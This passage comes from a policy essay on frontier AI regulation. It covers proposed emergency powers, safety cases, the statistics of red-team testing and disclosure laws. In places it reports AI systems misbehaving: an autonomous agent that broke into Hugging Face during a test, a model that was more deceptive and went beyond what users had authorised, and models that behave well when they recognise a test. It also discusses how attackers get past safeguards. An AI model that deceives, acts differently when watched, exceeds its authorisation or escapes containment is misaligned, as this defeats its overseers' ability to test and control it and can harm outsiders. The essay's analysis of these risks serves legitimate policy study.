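The bill would also make this process the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Courts would refuse to enforce any other restriction on that ground. This looks like a response to episodes such as the June suspension, but it might not have prevented that one. The government could say that its directive was about foreign access or weak safeguards, not an imminent catastrophe. The bill's protections would then not apply, so officials could face fewer procedural limits when they claimed a smaller danger.

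### What "imminent" does to an uncertain risk

In ordinary speech, a danger is imminent if it is about to happen. That describes a cyberattack in progress better than it describes most of the catastrophes that frontier laws aim to prevent. Suppose one model has a 50 percent chance of causing an attack next week that would kill 60 people, for an expected loss of 30 lives. Another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone cause an epidemic that would kill a million people, for an expected loss of 1,000 lives a year. A Secretary limited to imminent harms could stop the first model but probably not the second, even though the second would cause far more expected deaths.

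The FRONTIER Act's definition of "imminent" is looser than the ordinary meaning. The bill describes an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties or very large damage. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the harm can be years away. The second model would qualify if a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as material, which the bill doesn't specify.

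A developer's lawyers would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, since any catastrophic risk a model poses today is already "present". They could point out that the power appears under the heading of emergency orders, expires quickly and allows the Secretary to skip the usual warning. A court might well agree that Congress meant something close to an emergency. The choice between these readings would matter more than most of the bill's procedural detail, and Congress could settle it by specifying in one sentence whether the risk or the harm must be imminent.

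The choice of reading matters in the virology company's case. Under the narrow reading, the Secretary would need evidence that somebody was close to using the model for a weapon, which an inconclusive trial would not provide. Under the broad reading, the dispute would be about whether the risk was material. The trial and the broken filters might be enough evidence of that for 45 days, but the case would get harder to make at each renewal without better evidence.

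If the company were very large, the Under Secretary could respond to an uncertain risk by ordering a special assessment, at any time, to monitor a significant change in risk, without first showing that any danger was imminent. The assessment could give officials a better answer than the company's small trial, but the company could keep selling the model while the verifier worked.

Timing is a bigger problem for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. An emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but it can't retrieve copies that other people have already downloaded. The Secretary would have to stop such a model before release, when nobody has misused it yet and evidence of imminent danger is likely to be weakest. A transparency report might not help, because the developer can publish it on the day of release.

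### A judge, a secretary or a duty of care

Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill that would leave the decision to a court. Politico reported it on October 16, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* carries a Reuters summary. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, but the draft covers fewer causes, omitting chemical and nuclear weapons, among others.

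An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft reflected the company's "Advanced AI Framework", published earlier in 2026. The draft would require developers to test their models, disclose the findings and submit to independent evaluation. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Within the government, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model.

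| Measure | Who can stop a model | What the government must show | What happens during a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | The developer may release |
| Export-control directive, June 2026 | Commerce Department | No published standard | Anthropic's models stayed offline |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | The model can be off the market for up to 45 days before a final order |
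| Anthropic's draft, as reported | Federal judge | Foreseeable, imminent risk from one of three causes | The model probably stays available until the judge acts |

A judge offers more protection against a politically motivated suspension, which matters to a company that had just experienced the June directive. But a judge would have to assess technical evidence quickly, perhaps while experts from each side disagreed about it. If the court took six weeks to rule, users would have access to the model during that time under Anthropic's approach, but not under a provisional order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules in September, according to Reuters.

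Senate negotiators have discussed putting more of the burden on developers. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in mid-September that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were considering a duty of care. Under it, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also debating a role for federal courts in blocking unsafe models.

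That would revive the central duty in SB 1047, but once the Secretary asked, the company would have to show that it had been careful, whereas SB 1047 would have required the state to show that it had been careless. The company still wouldn't have to show that its model was safe, and it could release the model before anyone asked. The virology company might satisfy the Secretary by explaining why it had blocked the two known attacks and kept its trial small, if officials accepted those choices as reasonable. Reuters could not determine what "reasonable" would mean. WLRN's survey of legislation, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), listed the senators' bill among those not yet formally introduced.

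Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other officials. It would also require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a gap between the bill and that breach, which began inside a test of an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured tests. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no such limit, since it extends to development and internal use.

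### What would happen to the state laws

Most of these proposals would limit the states' power to regulate AI. The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt, or override, state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

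Under the July text, a state could perhaps still ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban isn't a rule about disclosure, auditing or reporting. Ordinary negligence law would still apply, since the bill preserves generally applicable laws. But a state could not make a developer obtain outside certification before release. These distinctions would probably end up in court.

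In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers for breaking the federal disclosure and verification rules. They could not pursue a violation while the federal government was suing over it. States would lose the freedom to fix weaknesses that Congress left in the rules, the way Illinois added an audit to California's regulatory model.

Congress has repeatedly resisted pre-empting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach pre-emption to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 Trump instead ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws that it considered onerous, according to Broadband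 Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, released in June 2026 as the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. In response, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter of opposition. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that one signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose transparency bill died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a February letter. The FRONTIER Act's restriction on states is narrower but has no expiry date, so states would lose their authority over the subjects it covers until Congress changed the law.

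### The bills in December 2026

None of these bills has become law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible floor vote in December. The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers starting in January.

Citing Politico, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. Her version would displace only less strict state laws, creating a federal minimum that states could exceed. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. She published a summary on November 19, but there was no bill text as of November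 26. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own testing and audit bill, also with a federal minimum.

Some Democrats want more than a power to intervene after release. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed that independent auditors verify compliance with federal safeguards before a developer releases a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. If a failed audit blocked release, her plan would be a form of approval based on government-written standards. She could now become the committee's chair.

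Trump would still have to sign any bill, and in September he said existing powers were adequate. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 seats or more in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need the support of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

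## Can a developer prove acceptable risk when dangerous capabilities cannot be ruled out?

If release depended on proof, developers would need an agreed way to present their evidence. The usual suggestion is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The simplest safety case is that a model cannot do anything catastrophic. Since 2025, however, Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that they could not rule out dangerous capabilities in some models. For those models, they have to argue instead that their safeguards will hold. Tests alone can't show this with the certainty that *Affirmative safety* asked for, so whoever bears the burden of proof will often fail to meet it.

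### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim in a safety case states what is safe, in what setting and for how long. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones, each supported by evidence. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) report that six British industries use the method, and they adapt it to AI catastrophes. The central claim in their version is that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period is below a threshold, such as 0.1 percent, so the developer doesn't have to show that there is no risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean only that a system does not pose unacceptable risk.

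In the method Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer first describes everything it plans to deploy, including the monitoring software and the staff who review alerts. It then translates "no catastrophe" into specific outcomes to prevent, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. Next, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that customers who can retrain the model will follow the terms of service. Finally, it examines each part of the system separately, and then how the parts could cause harm together.

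A reviewer can assign a probability to each claim and add up the probabilities. If a developer found three routes to a catastrophe and estimated each at 1 in 3,000, the total would be about 0.1 percent, the example threshold. That total would omit a fourth route that nobody had thought of.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments into four types and expect developers to move down the list as models become more powerful.

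| Type | What the developer argues | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions | Someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities |
| Control | Safeguards prevent the model and its users from causing one | Someone gets past the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | It behaves differently outside the tests |
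| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system safe | The advisers are mistaken or dishonest |

They rated 16 examples of these arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three.

### How saturation removes the simplest argument

An inability argument is simple because it doesn't depend on how the developer or its customers behave. If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, it doesn't matter much whether its filters work or someone steals its weights.

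To make the argument, a red team lists the ways someone could use an unrestricted model to cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler tasks that any model capable of carrying out those plans could also do. The model must fail these tasks even after the developer has trained it to do them. The developer also has to argue that this training would have revealed a hidden ability, that later changes won't add one, and that the red team was roughly as inventive as real attackers. The last point is hard to establish because outsiders may build software around the model that makes it more capable.

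Once a model scores near the top of a test for a dangerous capability, the test is saturated and can no longer show that the capability is absent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier models already outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. But high scores don't prove that a model is dangerous, because a model that can answer questions about biology can't necessarily guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work.

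*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) attributes this point to the researcher Luca Righetti, who also thinks a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect. So when models saturate a test, the developer loses its evidence of safety, but the government does not gain evidence of danger. The developer can commission a harder test, which helps until models saturate that one too.

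The developer then usually needs a control argument. The developer might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, limit sensitive functions to vetted customers, watch for suspicious accounts and protect the weights against theft. In Clymer and colleagues' version, the developer assumes that some users will pursue the best strategy available to them, and a red team tries to show that even that strategy would fail. The argument depends on the company keeping every safeguard working. Developers of open-weight models largely can't use it, because people who download a model can remove most of the safeguards.

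### What a clean run of tests can show

Suppose testers try 300 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is below about 1 percent.

The upper bound after *n* clean trials is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n* when *p* is small.

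| Success rate to exclude, with 95 percent confidence | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 300 |
| 0.1 percent | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

Three hundred clean trials are compatible with a rate of zero or of just under 1 percent. If the law set a limit of 0.5 percent, neither a developer that had to prove compliance nor a government that had to prove a violation could do so. Doubling the number of trials would allow the developer to prove compliance if they were all clean. A single success among the original 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 percent. The developer could fix the flaw, but it would then need a new set of trials, because the old ones tested a different system.

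The amount of testing needed also depends on how often people who get past the safeguards would go on to cause a catastrophe, which nobody has measured. If 1,000 people a year tried to misuse the model, keeping the yearly chance that any of them got past the safeguards below 0.1 percent would require a success rate of about 1 in a million per attempt, and so 3 million trials without a success. But most people who got past the safeguards would still fail to cause a catastrophe. If only 1 in 1,000 of them caused one, a success rate of 0.1 percent per attempt would keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe just as low, and 3,000 trials without a success would be enough.

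Computers can run millions of written prompts, so the number of tests isn't always an obstacle. It is a much bigger one for experiments with people in laboratories.

A developer can reduce the number of trials by testing its safeguards separately. If each of three safeguards lets through 1 attempt in 100, and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million attempts. Supporting a rate of 1 in 100 for each safeguard takes about 900 trials in total, with no failures. But a disguised request that gets past one safeguard may well get past the others. If just 1 attempt in 1,000 got past all three for the same reason, the true rate would be at least 1,000 times the calculated rate.

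### Why attackers are unlike random trials

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers can violate the first assumption without noticing. If 300 prompts are rewordings of 10 basic ideas, and the model treats all versions of an idea alike, the prompts provide about as much evidence as 10 trials. The upper bound is then about 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

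Attackers also learn from each other. Suppose that 1 prompt in 100,000 defeats the safeguards. A random sample of 300 prompts would miss such prompts 99.7 percent of the time, but an attacker who found one could reuse it and post it online. The success rate among people who had read the post might then be close to 100 percent. Clymer and colleagues warn that users may together put far more effort into finding such weaknesses than the evaluators did.

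The way people use a model changes too. A customer may connect it to new tools or retrain it on new data, which the original tests didn't cover. Clymer and colleagues therefore tie a safety case to a deployment window, a fixed period after which the developer must seek a reassessment. This limits how outdated the evidence can become, but a new method of attack can appear within a week.

Models that recognise tests cause a different problem. If a model behaved well whenever it noticed a test and noticed half of them, only 150 of the 300 trials would provide evidence about its real behaviour, and the bound would double to 2 percent. If it noticed every test, the trials would provide almost no evidence, and running more wouldn't help. OpenAI's September guidelines on training recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting levels at which this would block a run, according to The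 Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But a model that recognised tests without showing detectable signs of it would not trigger the block.

Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has said evaluations can't currently certify that a system is safe. Testing can still find flaws, and if a model fails a serious test, everyone has a reason to wait.

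### The 2025 biology trial

Righetti suggested starting with an experiment that would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon, and working back from there to something practical. He was later a senior author on the trial by Hong and colleagues, which comes closest to that ideal experiment.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work on five tasks. Together the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers. The assessors didn't know who had used a model.

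Four people in the model group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and two more successes would have put the model group ahead.

Other results favoured the models. The model group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. It also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. When they pooled the results, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with models making success about a quarter less likely or more than 2.5 times as likely. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models did not substantially increase completion of the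 complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit.

Suppose a law barred the release of any model that at least doubled a novice's chance of success. Whichever side had the burden of proof would lose. The government could not prove a breach because the estimate is only 1.4, and the developer could not prove compliance because the interval extends to 2.62. The same is true of any limit inside the interval. If the limit were a tripling, the developer could probably pass, although a strict regulator might object that the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing the low completion rates.

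The obvious remedy is a much bigger trial. With a baseline completion rate of 6.6 percent, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 1.4-fold increase, more than 20 times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had. They could use fewer people by measuring partial progress, but then they would have to show that partial progress predicts the danger.

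The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, while developers kept releasing more capable models. A reassuring trial result for one model is weak evidence about its successor, because the successor's greater capability is the reason for concern.

### Three models that developers could not clear

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it had not determined that the model had crossed the danger threshold in its policy, but could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. The policy required Anthropic to apply the stronger protections unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold,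 so this uncertainty was enough to require them.

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI treated the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI released it with additional safeguards.

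Uncertainty about GPT-6 Astra's capabilities also affected its development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that the model might have "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. Staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

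OpenAI had separately paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it intended to release. OpenAI said in August that it was keeping its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the safeguards. On September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and two days later it began releasing the model. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

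All three models reached customers. Uncertainty about the models' capabilities led the companies to add safeguards and, in Astra's case, to delay some of the work, but each company then decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough. The burden of proof was therefore real when the companies assessed capabilities but much lighter when they assessed safeguards. The absence of a known catastrophe does not show that these decisions were safe, because each product's release is a single trial, and a year without a disaster is almost as likely if the risk is 1 in 100 as if it is 1 in a million.

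OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of problems it had observed rather than risks it couldn't rule out. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems on both problems in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

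### One model under seven rules

The comparison below applies each rule to a hypothetical first release of ChatGPT agent, in which OpenAI has the same evidence and safeguards it had in July 2025.

| Rule | What OpenAI must do | Who may object | Does it ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own policy | Treat the model as dangerous and add safeguards | Reviewers inside the company | Yes, as it did |
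| Disclosure (California) | Publish its framework and a report on the model, and follow the framework | Nobody before release; the state may sue over a breach | Yes |
| Disclosure with audit (Illinois) | The same, and undergo a yearly audit | An auditor, about compliance only | Yes |
| EU Act and Code of Practice | Explain why it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin | The Commission, usually after release | Yes, if OpenAI accepts its own argument |
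| Reasonable care (final SB 1047) | Test carefully, add appropriate safeguards and avoid unreasonable risk | The state Attorney General, in court | Probably, at OpenAI's legal risk |
| Suspension power (FRONTIER Act) | Give a licensed verifier full access | The verifier, and the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model | Yes, unless the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Approval with a fixed limit (*Affirmative safety*) | Show that the biological risk is below 1 in 100,000 | The regulator, before release | Not on this evidence |

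SB 1047's first version would probably also have allowed the release, with reasonable safeguards.

OpenAI has already done much of what the disclosure rows require. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the EU Act. OpenAI (2026) says that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. California may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the older document.

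In the last row, the numerical limit matters as much as the need for permission. A regulator that asked for a convincing argument without a number might have accepted the safeguards and allowed the release.

### OpenAI's call for safety cases before training

By September 2026, OpenAI was asking for a stronger demonstration than the state laws require. Sam Altman said on September 14 that the company prepared explicit safety cases before certain training runs it expected to significantly increase a model's capabilities, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged it would be hard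 to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that engineers have not seen before.

The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave, confines it during training and monitors what it does. The run would pause automatically if a priority alert went unanswered. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the internal checks. Another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the claims, and the company would publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

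The guidelines apply only to this stage of training, not to using or releasing the finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. But a training rule covers a risk that release rules miss, because an agent that escapes from a test environment can harm outsiders before anyone has decided whether to release it, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

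On November 30 the company extended the idea to the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for shared standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. In principle, this is an affirmative safety demonstration, but the proposal left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

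In an essay published a few hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was more specific about the role of governments. He proposed risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and mandatory tests by the government or an approved third party. Under his proposal, authorities could block releases that posed unacceptable risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. They could also block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without safeguards improving to match, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

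Legislators who adopted Amodei's outline would have to specify whether officials must find an unacceptable risk before they block a model, or whether a model that exceeds a capability limit is blocked until its developer shows better safeguards.

### Are risk limits arbitrary?

Critics of approval can point out that the proposed limits have no scientific basis. Clymer and colleagues use 0.1 percent as an example limit on the risk of a catastrophe, whereas Wasil and colleagues suggest 1 in 100,000 for their worst categories, which is a hundred times stricter. Nobody derived either figure from data about AI. A regulator could defend either limit, so a company that spent years meeting the looser one could be banned under the stricter one.

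Supporters can reply that every decision to release a model accepts some risk, whether or not anyone writes it down. In Amodei's words, "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Publishing a limit at least lets people argue about it before an accident. Aviation regulators require more severe outcomes to be less likely, and Clymer and colleagues recommend the same for AI. At the May 2024 Seoul summit, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds while the data remain poor.

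That is a good answer to the complaint that the number is a matter of judgement, since speed limits are too. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that nobody can tell whether a model meets the limit. A driver can check a speedometer, but 300 clean trials aren't enough for a developer to establish a probability as low as 1 in 100,000.

Regulators could instead set limits on something measurable, such as a test score, but then they would be regulating a proxy. OpenAI's proposal, for example, would base its capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reported, citing TechCrunch. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures.

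A more workable limit might specify the evidence as well as the risk. A regulator could require, say, 3,000 attempts by independent attackers, all unsuccessful, using methods the developer had not seen, with a new round every six months. The number would still be arbitrary, and meeting the requirement would not prove that the risk was below 0.1 percent. But developers would know what they had to do, and outsiders could check whether they had done it.

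Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier AI risks, and say that some emerging practices may undermine established methods. Some politicians favor a ban over risk thresholds. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, though a ban would still need a test for which systems are too powerful.

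### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson made the best-known criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In her view, engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have them search for ways it could be dangerous.

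Her main example was the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, written a few years earlier, which should have identified the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that people had treated the work as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after more than 30 years of flying. The manufacturer had left many hazards unresolved, and neither the Ministry of Defence team nor its independent adviser caught the failure.

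An AI company would face the same temptation with more money at stake. Its staff would write the safety case after the company had spent heavily on training the model, and while competitors were about to release their own. They could easily assume the model was safe because earlier models had caused no catastrophe, just as the Nimrod was assumed to be safe because it had flown for 30 years.

Supporters of safety cases reply that someone should be assigned to argue the other side. Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers also consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. They want auditors to keep investigating after release and to revoke approval if new evidence undermines the safety case. OpenAI's written dissents serve a similar purpose during training.

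These measures probably help, but the dissenter and everyone with a veto in OpenAI's process work for OpenAI. Thezvi called the guidelines far better than current practice and wanted board members and technical staff to have vetoes too. He also doubted that completing every item on the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worried about relying on a list of known risks. A dissenter who reviews only the listed risks may miss the same risk that the list's author missed.

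Outside reviewers can fail too, as the Nimrod's independent adviser did. They are more likely to find errors if they can run their own tests and won't lose business for reporting bad results. A disclosure law doesn't avoid confirmation bias either, because the developer writes the transparency report and chooses much of what goes into it. A safety case at least requires the developer to set out the steps between its evidence and its conclusion, so a critic can point to any step that fails.

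## Does mandatory disclosure change what developers do?

A disclosure law leaves the release decision with the developer, so it reduces risk only if having to publish leads the developer to test more, add safeguards or hold a model back. Mandatory publication has probably changed behaviour in some other industries, though the best-known evidence is weaker than commonly believed. In frontier AI, California's SB 53 has produced new documents, which helped outsiders spot one possible breach. There is much less evidence that the law has changed a developer's decision about a dangerous model.

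### How publication could reduce risk

Customers and investors might respond to what developers disclose. A hospital choosing between two models could prefer the one with better-tested safeguards, and a pension fund could sell its shares in a careless developer. They would need information they can understand and compare, and a reason to act on it. Customers have little reason to act on disclosures about catastrophic risk, because a bank that uses a model to write software would suffer almost none of the harm if the same model helped a stranger start an epidemic. Investors have a somewhat stronger reason, since a disaster could bankrupt the developer, but they can't lose more than their shares are worth.

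Published statements can also become evidence in court, but only if they are specific enough to be false and someone has the right to sue and a way to find out what happened. Regulators can learn from disclosures too, if the reports describe failures short of disaster, arrive often enough to show a pattern, and reach officials who can change the rules.

Employees can compare a published plan with what they see at work. For whistleblowing to work, the plan must therefore contain definite commitments, employees must have legal protection, and an official must be able to act on their reports.

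Penalties for breaking a safety plan can change what a developer does only if the plan makes a precise promise, someone notices the breach, and the fine is large enough to matter. Suppose releasing a model a month early is worth $50 million to a company, and the company thinks it has a one in five chance of paying SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. The expected fine is $200,000, far too little to change a decision based purely on money. The company might care more about the embarrassment of an investigation.

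### Restaurant grades and toxic releases

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced restaurant window cards showing a hygiene grade of A, B or C from a health inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in the county with those elsewhere in California, before and after the change. It estimated that the cards cut admissions by 20 percent. Inspection scores rose, and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole drop in admissions, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had improved their hygiene.

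This became a standard example of disclosure that works, but the health result has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the cards appeared, so illness in Los Angeles was likely to fall anyway. The same method also showed an "effect" in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading.

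The US Toxics Release Inventory is a closer comparison with AI, because a factory's pollution mostly harms the people who live nearby rather than its customers. Congress created the inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report how much of each listed chemical they release every year, but the inventory sets no limit on the amount. Reported releases of the chemicals it tracked from the start fell by roughly 45 percent between 1988 and the late 1990s. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the first published figures lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out.

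Other pollution rules tightened over the same years, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the inventory. The factories also supplied the numbers themselves. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared those numbers with readings from government air monitors and found that the reported reductions did not always match.

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the broadest case against this kind of law, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2011) argued that legislators like disclosure because it looks helpful and costs the government little, while the people it is supposed to help get far more information than they can read or understand. Archon Fung and colleagues, whose study of 18 transparency policies is cited in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), were less dismissive. They found that disclosures often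 failed because the information was poor or companies found loopholes, but thought disclosure could work if designed around its users.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider wrote mainly about ordinary people making complicated choices, such as patients and borrowers. Their argument is weaker against SB 53, because the likely readers of a system card are researchers, journalists and officials rather than ChatGPT users. These readers have the time and much of the expertise needed to understand one.

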